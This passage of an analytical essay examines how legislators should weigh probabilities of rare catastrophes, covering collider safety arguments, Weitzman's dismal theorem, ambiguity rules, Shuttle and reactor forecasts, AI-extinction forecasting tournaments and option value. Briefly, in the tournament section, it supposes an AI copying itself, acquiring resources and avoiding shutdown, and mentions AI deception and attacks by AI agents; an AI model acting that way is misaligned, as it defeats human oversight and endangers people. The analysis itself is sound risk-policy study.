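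Some people conclude that the mean is the wrong figure to use. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on forecasting AI, warns that "means are misleading". It uses a survey of 42 people about six steps that would all have to happen before an out-of-control AI caused a catastrophe. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. But if any one step is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe. After allowing for uncertainty about each step, the essay gives a best estimate of 1.6% and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

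The median is a good guide to whether we probably live in a low-risk world, but not to how much to spend on protection before we find out, because the high-risk worlds account for most of the expected harm. Even by the essay's own account, most measures that were cost-effective before its analysis would remain so.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against refusing to calculate with such rough numbers, because risk managers usually have to extract imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' judgments, and cannot avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. That seems right, but it supports testing several curves rather than relying on one.

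### When a safety argument is itself wrong

Sometimes there is a specific reason to believe in the upper tail. An expert who gives a very low probability usually has an argument for it, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

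where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. A safety report provides only P(X | A). Suppose the report's figure is 1 in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The true estimate should then be just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

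The European safety assessment of the Brookhaven collider put the risk from strangelets below 1 in 500 million a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. On Posner's figures, the collider was worth running only if the risk was below about 1 in 12 million a year. With a 0.3% chance of a flawed argument, it would not be worth running if the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw was more than about 1 in 36,000.

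The assessment turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived cosmic rays for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were.

Ord and colleagues asked how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming such a low figure without further argument would be too bold.

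The overall risk then depends mainly on P(X | not A), the probability of the harm if the safety argument is flawed, which "Probing the Improbable" acknowledges is the hardest part to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the gap they had found in one safety argument, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, two thousand times lower than the original limit. The next correction may not be reassuring, but this one suggests that a mistake in a safety report often leaves the danger as small as before.

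Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped assess the collider's safety, objected that he could apply the same 1 in 1,000 chance of error "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that his analysis applied only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. Ord's paper gives a better reply, which resembles Manson's answer to bare possibilities. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to destroy it. The formula matters when someone has described a possible mechanism for disaster and the case for safety depends on an argument that the mechanism won't work.

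Mangano's own figures show why the correction is needed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that he spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody can be nearly that confident of having made no mistake. Several independent arguments can reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail. Mangano and Steven Giddings made three in their assessment. First, any black holes the collider made should evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped any that cosmic rays made, so its survival is evidence of safety. Third, even if the black holes neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the survival of dense stars would still show that they were harmless.

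In the invented case, a 1% chance that the experts' reasoning is flawed, combined with a 1% chance of disaster if it is, would reach the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000. The legislator should first ask whether the experts' range already allows for such mistakes, so that she doesn't count the same doubt twice.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The invented disaster costs exactly $10 trillion, so the expected loss can't exceed that amount. When the size of the loss is also uncertain, the expected loss may have no limit. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss is ten times less likely. Each size of loss adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase were a hundred times less likely, the total would settle at about $11 billion. Statisticians call a tail "fat" when extreme outcomes become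 rarer only slowly.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are hard to avoid. In the simplest version of his model, the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Once they allow for errors in that estimate, their predictions follow a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. An extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, and in the model its value rises faster than the probability of extreme poverty falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite.

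To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption. He tied it to a number λ, which measures how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, much like the value of a statistical life. If M is the amount of consumption we would give up today for one more unit in the future, his "dismal theorem" is that, however much data we have,

E[M] → ∞ as λ → ∞

How much we should pay to avoid the end of civilization depends on how bad we think it would be, and the amount has no upper limit. For climate change, Martin Weitzman used a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, which he admitted were extremely crude guesses.

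Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs special conditions. An extra dollar must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. That would oblige society to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10 to the power of a million. The tail must also be very fat. In his simplified version, let a be people's aversion to risk and t the thinness of the tail. The expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if

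a ≥ t + 1

Nordhaus estimated t from severe falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for the whole sample and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower figure, a would have to be at least 3.4, whereas Weitzman used 2 in his illustration. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would not warm the Earth by more than about 12°C.

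This is a strong reply to the claim that the expected loss from climate change is infinite, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. As Weitzman had pointed out, cutting off the tail replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where one cuts. He later wrote that he was more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). Past recessions and wars may also be a poor guide to an unprecedented disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem" in *Dark Speculation*. They think it is especially serious for advanced AI, because nobody can list all the catastrophes to which an analyst should assign probabilities.

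Nordhaus illustrates a useful test with a rule about building near a geological fault. Planners first work out a safe distance using only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then add those expected once in a thousand years, and so on. They can rely on the distance if it soon stops changing, but if it keeps growing, cost-benefit analysis gives no stable result. In the invented case, the expected loss is $565 million if the lognormal distribution is cut off at a probability of 1 in 1,000, $1.14 billion at 1 in 100 and $1.49 billion at 1 in 10, and it barely rises after that. The cap is the best choice at every cutoff, so the decision is stable even though the tail changes the expected loss.

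### Rules that penalize ignorance

Many people prefer a known probability to an unknown one with the same average, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this with two urns of 100 red and black balls, one split evenly and the other in an unknown mixture. People often prefer to bet on the evenly split urn, whichever color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the other urn can justify both choices, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely.

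Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989) proposes a rule that permits such preferences. The decision-maker considers a set of possible probabilities, works out each option's expected result under the probability least favorable to it, and chooses the option for which that result is best. Unlike plain maximin, this rule uses probabilities. If the set is the experts' range, the worst probability is 1 in 1,000. Leaving the activity alone then has an expected result of $1 billion minus $10 billion, or −$9 billion a year. The cap gives $700 million minus $2 billion, or −$1.3 billion, and the ban gives zero. The rule therefore favors the ban but, unlike maximin, ranks the cap well above doing nothing.

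The weakness is that only the top of the range affects the decision. If the experts had given a 99% range instead of a 95% one, the top would have risen to about 1 in 240 without any change in what they believed.

A milder rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If the legislator gave the worst case a weight of less than 4%, she would leave the activity alone. Between 4% and 35% she would choose the cap, and above 35% the ban. Because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, choosing a weight amounts to choosing a single probability. The lognormal mean corresponds to a weight of about 16%.

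Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a "smooth" model in 2005 that uses the whole range. The decision-maker assigns a weight to each possible probability, works out the expected result under each, and then averages those results after applying a curve that makes bad ones count for more:

value = sum of weight × φ(expected result)

where φ is the curve. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. As it bends more sharply, the model approaches the worst-case rule.

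Suppose the legislator puts a 5% weight on a probability of 1 in 1,000, 90% on 1 in 100,000 and 5% on 1 in 10 million. To make the calculation easier, let φ be a line with a single bend instead of a smooth curve, so that it counts every expected loss k times as heavily as a gain. With k = 1, leaving the activity alone scores $410 million and the cap scores $580 million. With k = 2, the scores are −$40 million and $520 million. The ban always scores zero, so it scores higher than the cap only when k reaches about 10.

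| Rule | No restriction | Cap | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | $900 million | $680 million | 0 | No restriction |
| Lognormal mean | −$580 million | $380 million | 0 | Cap |
| Worst case in the range | −$9 billion | −$1.3 billion | 0 | Ban |
| Half worst case, half best case | −$4 billion | −$300 million | 0 | Ban |
| Bent line, losses count double | −$40 million | $520 million | 0 | Cap |

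The ban's score of zero makes it look better than it is, because the example leaves out any dangers of the ban. A legislator who judges nuclear reactors by their worst case should judge closing them the same way.

Ambiguity aversion can also make people avoid free information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn. You win $100 if the result is heads and red or tails and black, so your chance is exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. But if you see the coin land heads, you win only if the ball is red, and in the worst case the urn has no red balls. Tails is just as bad, because there may be no black balls. Under the worst-case rule, the bet is worth $50 before you see the coin and nothing afterwards, so you would pay to avoid seeing it.

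Nehring (2016) warns that when economists treat ambiguity as a matter of taste, they tend to lose sight of the ambiguity itself and focus on people's aversion to it. The difference is important for a legislator because thin evidence about a chemical is a fact she can report to the public, while k = 10 is a preference she would be imposing on them. It seems better to use the mean, check how far it depends on the tail, and defend any extra caution openly as a value judgment.

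### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and must estimate the chance of rolling a star.

You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the *belief* in a star, meaning the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. Two sides definitely have no star and three are hidden, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

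Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, which is no ignorance. She might also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which is almost complete ignorance. Policymakers would want to know which she means, so Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

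Those questions are worth asking, but the answers don't replace a probability. The expert who knows almost nothing gets 25% from the ratio of two small amounts of evidence, and a small change in either could make it 10% or 50%. A legislator who has only a belief and a plausibility still needs a rule for choosing between them. If she treats them as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, which Lohn says is not always correct, then using the plausibility means following the worst-case rule.

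The method can also give very different answers when experts disagree. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard formula called Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming. He also acknowledges that experts may judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probability because they have had less practice.

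## How far experts' estimates of rare disasters can be trusted

A legislator has to get a wide range of probabilities from experts, whatever rule she then applies to it. If the experts are wrong by a factor of a thousand, careful arithmetic won't correct the error. One way to find out how wrong experts can be is to compare their estimates with the records of dangerous machines that ran long enough to have disasters.

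### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

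Some evidence supported the higher figure. A safety officer had reviewed the records of nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket, and that special care might reduce the risk to about 1 in 100. By contrast, one manager first told Feynman that he could not quantify the risk of engine failure, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

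NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in 1.1 million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA later put the risk for each of the first few at roughly 1 in 10.

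Experts on nuclear reactors did better. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They listed sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, such as a leaking pipe followed by a pump that doesn't start. They estimated the probability of each step, multiplied the probabilities in each sequence and added the results. This gave each reactor a chance of about 1 in 20,000 a year of a core melt, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000.

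The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Severe core accidents occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors in Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years or so, or about one damaged reactor per 4,000. Counting smaller episodes of fuel melting at early reactors would raise the rate.

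| Estimate | Predicted | Later record | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle managers | 1 in 100,000 a flight | 1 in 68 | about 1,500 |
| Shuttle engineers | about 1 in 100 a flight | 1 in 68 | about 1.5 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 a reactor-year | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 6,700 | 3 to 5 |

Chernobyl is a poor test of the work of Rasmussen's team, which studied only two American reactors, both very different in design from Chernobyl's. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22%, so the American record doesn't contradict the estimate.

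In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated their uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether their figure was too high or too low. But the team's list of accident sequences was still useful. They had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as a greater danger than a large broken pipe, and the accident at Three Mile Island later began with a stuck valve that the operators misunderstood. The team had also decided that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk, a judgment that became much less convincing after a tsunami wrecked the plant at Fukushima.

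### A tournament on human extinction

Someone estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity has no record of earlier cases and no agreed list of components that might fail, but can ask many people for estimates and make them defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between June and October 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants made forecasts, debated them and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. No one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so on the long-term questions the organizers rewarded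 participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

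By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than the superforecasters had expected.

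This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low figure less weight, but not a strong one, because a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it will be. Three of the researchers involved, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are badly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

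### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

The institute ran a smaller exercise in April and May 2023 to find out whether the two sides had not talked for long enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts. It found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy, which funded the exercise, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Over eight weeks the typical skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

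A group of skeptics and a group of concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The debate did little to produce even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

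The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, by only about 1.2 points on average.

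Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general beliefs about how the world works. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

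The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The skeptics mostly expected such disasters to take longer to happen.

The researchers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the 250-fold gap at the start does not measure how much experts in general disagree. The gap also exaggerates the disagreement about policy. A 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of nearly 10 million lives, and several skeptics said that their own estimates were worryingly high. They also said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory would. They gave their figures before the attacks by AI agents that the San Francisco plaintiffs cite.

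### Percentages or odds

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The organizers later asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X".

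With a different version of the question, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The AI estimate was 200 times Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 with the first version and one three-thousandth of it with the second.

In the online discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the tournament's report, a reader suggested that people associate odds with very rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages with events like elections. People who think extinction is possible but extremely unlikely would then express the same opinion with very different numbers, depending on the format. That is plausible, but the organizers also showed people the odds of a lightning death when they switched to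 odds, and this may have mattered more than the switch. They also didn't run the comparison on superforecasters or experts, who have more practice with small probabilities and would probably be more consistent. A survey organizer could easily test this by giving each version to half the experts.

### When a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe

A more recent survey of experts produced far higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

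The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These numbers are less alarming than they look because the definition of catastrophe was broad. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. At $5 million a life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $5 trillion, fifty times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, a hundredth of the disaster in the invented case.

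If every catastrophe the experts had in mind only just passed the financial threshold, the 21.5% would imply an expected loss of about $4.3 billion a year. If each killed a million people, the expected loss would be about $215 billion a year. We can't tell from the survey which figure is closer, because the experts gave one probability for all the kinds of harm together. Financial and political harms probably account for much of that probability, since risks such as unemployment and the accidental spread of false information also passed 10%, and it is hard to see how those would kill a million people in five years.

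The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different definitions make comparison difficult.

The paper also acknowledges other limits. Some experts volunteered, and only a fifth of the 826 invited by email or through colleagues completed the survey, so worried people may be overrepresented. Adding up the 18 risks would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they overlap and may have common causes. The survey is still useful for comparing AI risks with one another, which was its main purpose.

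### Two ways to pool 0.1% and 25%

A legislator who hears from both skeptics and concerned experts may want a single figure. Suppose she pools the medians with which the two groups began, 0.1% and 25%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 25%) ÷ 2 ≈ 12.6%

She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so the groups' odds are about 0.001 and 0.333. She multiplies them, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

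√(0.001 × 0.333) ≈ 0.018, which gives 0.018 ÷ 1.018 ≈ 1.8%

The first answer is seven times the second. If a restriction were worthwhile only above 5%, her support for it would depend on which formula she used.

The arithmetic mean makes sense when the experts rely on rival theories and the person combining their estimates can't tell whose theory is right. If there is a 50% chance that the skeptics are right and a 50% chance that the concerned group is, the overall probability of disaster is the average of their two estimates. The mean's weakness is that differences between low estimates barely affect it. If the skeptics had said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the mean would have fallen only from 12.6% to 12.5%.

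The geometric mean of odds is better when the experts share a theory and their errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether the estimates are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by ten, and the pooled odds also rise tenfold. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, pooling before the update would give 59% and pooling after it would give 39%, unless the group that had found such an event more likely was also given more weight.

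Some evidence supports pooling odds. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a version of this method beat simple averages on geopolitical questions. But those questions rarely involve tiny probabilities, where one extreme answer can pull the pooled figure almost to zero and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero. Several superforecasters in the tournament answered zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, excludes those answers from its pooled estimate, which raises the result.

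The arithmetic mean seems more appropriate for the dispute about AI, because the groups disagree about how the world works and the legislator needs an expected loss. It would also have given NASA a more accurate estimate. The managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and the engineers put it at 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 1 in 200 and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 3,100, while the actual rate was 1 in 68. Asking each side for its evidence would have helped NASA more than either average.

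The choice of experts can matter even more than the formula:

| Members of the panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine skeptics for each concerned expert | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Equal numbers | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Nine concerned experts for each skeptic | 22.5% | 15.7% |

A large panel does not guarantee independent opinions either. In the 2023 exercise, few things would change participants' minds more than seeing other members of their own group change theirs.

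### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough, and that we can't learn from extinct animals or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. This works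 fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers can count small impacts and use physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record would do little to show that an expert's estimates of rare disasters can be trusted. In one thought experiment, two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. To tell confidently which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another, the Brier score.

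Experts' estimates of extinction risk may be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives cautious forecasters a reason to aim high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens.

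Their deeper, political objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricts AI has to be able to explain the probability it relied on. They would reject restrictions on AI development and favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

Defenders of forecasting reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the need for one. A legislator who rejects the ban in the invented case on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the probability were below the break-even point. Words like "negligible" hide disagreement, since one person may mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves used numbers to make a disagreement clear. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at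 only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

This reply shows that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but not that anyone knows whether the true probability is above or below that limit. A legislator can also vote against a restriction for reasons other than cost and benefit, for example because she thinks the state must prove its case first.

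Another reply, from a reader in the comments under the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. The reader added that if policies should help even when the risk is low, they should surely also help when it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is the evidence-threshold view, which is a reasonable one to hold. But it doesn't reduce the danger, and someone who gives more weight to the safety of those exposed could reasonably put the burden on the companies.

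Their statistical argument is also less one-sided than it looks. Forecasters who give an event zero probability receive the infinite penalty only if it happens, and after human extinction nobody would be left to score the forecast. Until then, someone who gives every such disaster a one-in-a-billion chance will appear right every year, even if the true chance is 1 in 1,000. NASA's managers likewise appeared right about the shuttle's safety for 24 flights before they lost Challenger.

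Their objection to estimates given without reasons is stronger. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that only combine researchers' answers. The history of the Shuttle supports this view, because the safety officer's records of past rocket failures were more useful than any average of opinions.

### What an estimate should come with

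Before a probability counts for or against a restriction, a legislator or judge should be able to find out:

- *What the harm is.* The estimate should specify the kind of damage, its minimum size and the period. If it covers several sizes of harm, there should be a separate probability for each.
- *How much of the risk the restriction would remove.* The Delphi survey compared two scenarios, but "pragmatic" measures could mean different things to different experts.
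- *Who answered and how.* This includes how the organizers found the experts, how many declined, the exact wording of the question and whether another wording changed the answers.
- *The spread of answers.* If someone has pooled them, the individual figures and the method should be available too.
- *The reasoning.* A chain of steps, like the Reactor Safety Study's, lets critics attack each one. As Lohn recommends, experts should also state the evidence on each side and how much they don't know.
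- *What would change it.* Forecasters should name something observable within a few years that would raise or lower their estimate, and record by how much.

An estimate without the first two items can't be used in the cost-benefit test. One that has both but comes without reasons is still weak support for a ban, though it may be enough to justify a duty to investigate and report. That duty does much less harm if the estimate is wrong, and it may produce the missing evidence.

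## What waiting is worth when more can be learned

Evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban may still justify a delay if better evidence is on its way. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for land that someone wants to develop. An owner who leaves a wilderness alone this year can still build on it next year, but she can't restore it after building on it. If she expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, she has an extra reason to leave it alone for now.

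Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the example of a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then choose the plan with the higher total. Henry proved that this planner will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she doesn't mind risk, because she ignores the chance to decide later with better information.

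Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the correction as the difference between two averages. If B is the future value of building on the land, W is the value of leaving it wild and E means the average over everything the owner might learn, then

option value = E[max(B, W)] − max(E[B], E[W])

The first term is her average result if she learns the truth and then picks the better use. The second is her average result if she has to choose today and picks the use that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. This may not hold when other people react to the news. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) describes models in which more precise information makes a permanent collapse more likely. For example, a fragile bank might survive vague rumors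 but not the publication of its exact losses.

Even when the option value is positive, the owner may do better to act now, since waiting has disadvantages too. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action.

### A two-period example

Suppose that the activity in the invented case has not started yet, and the legislator is planning for two years. The activity would bring a benefit of $1 billion a year. There is a 6% chance that it is hazardous, in which case it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Otherwise it is safe. The average expected loss is $0.6 billion a year, so the activity passes the plain cost-benefit test, with a net gain of $0.4 billion a year.

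Now suppose that researchers will find out after one year whether the activity is hazardous, whether or not it goes ahead, and that the legislator cannot withdraw permission once she has given it. If she permits the activity now, she can expect 0.4 in each year, or 0.8 in total. If she waits, she gains nothing in the first year. In the second, she permits the activity and gains 1 if it turns out to be safe, which has a 94% chance, and bans it and gains nothing if it turns out to be hazardous. Her expected total is therefore 0.94, which is more than 0.8, so she should wait. The option value is the difference between the expected second-year results, 0.94 − 0.4 = 0.54. To keep the option, she gives up the 0.4 she could have expected in the first year.

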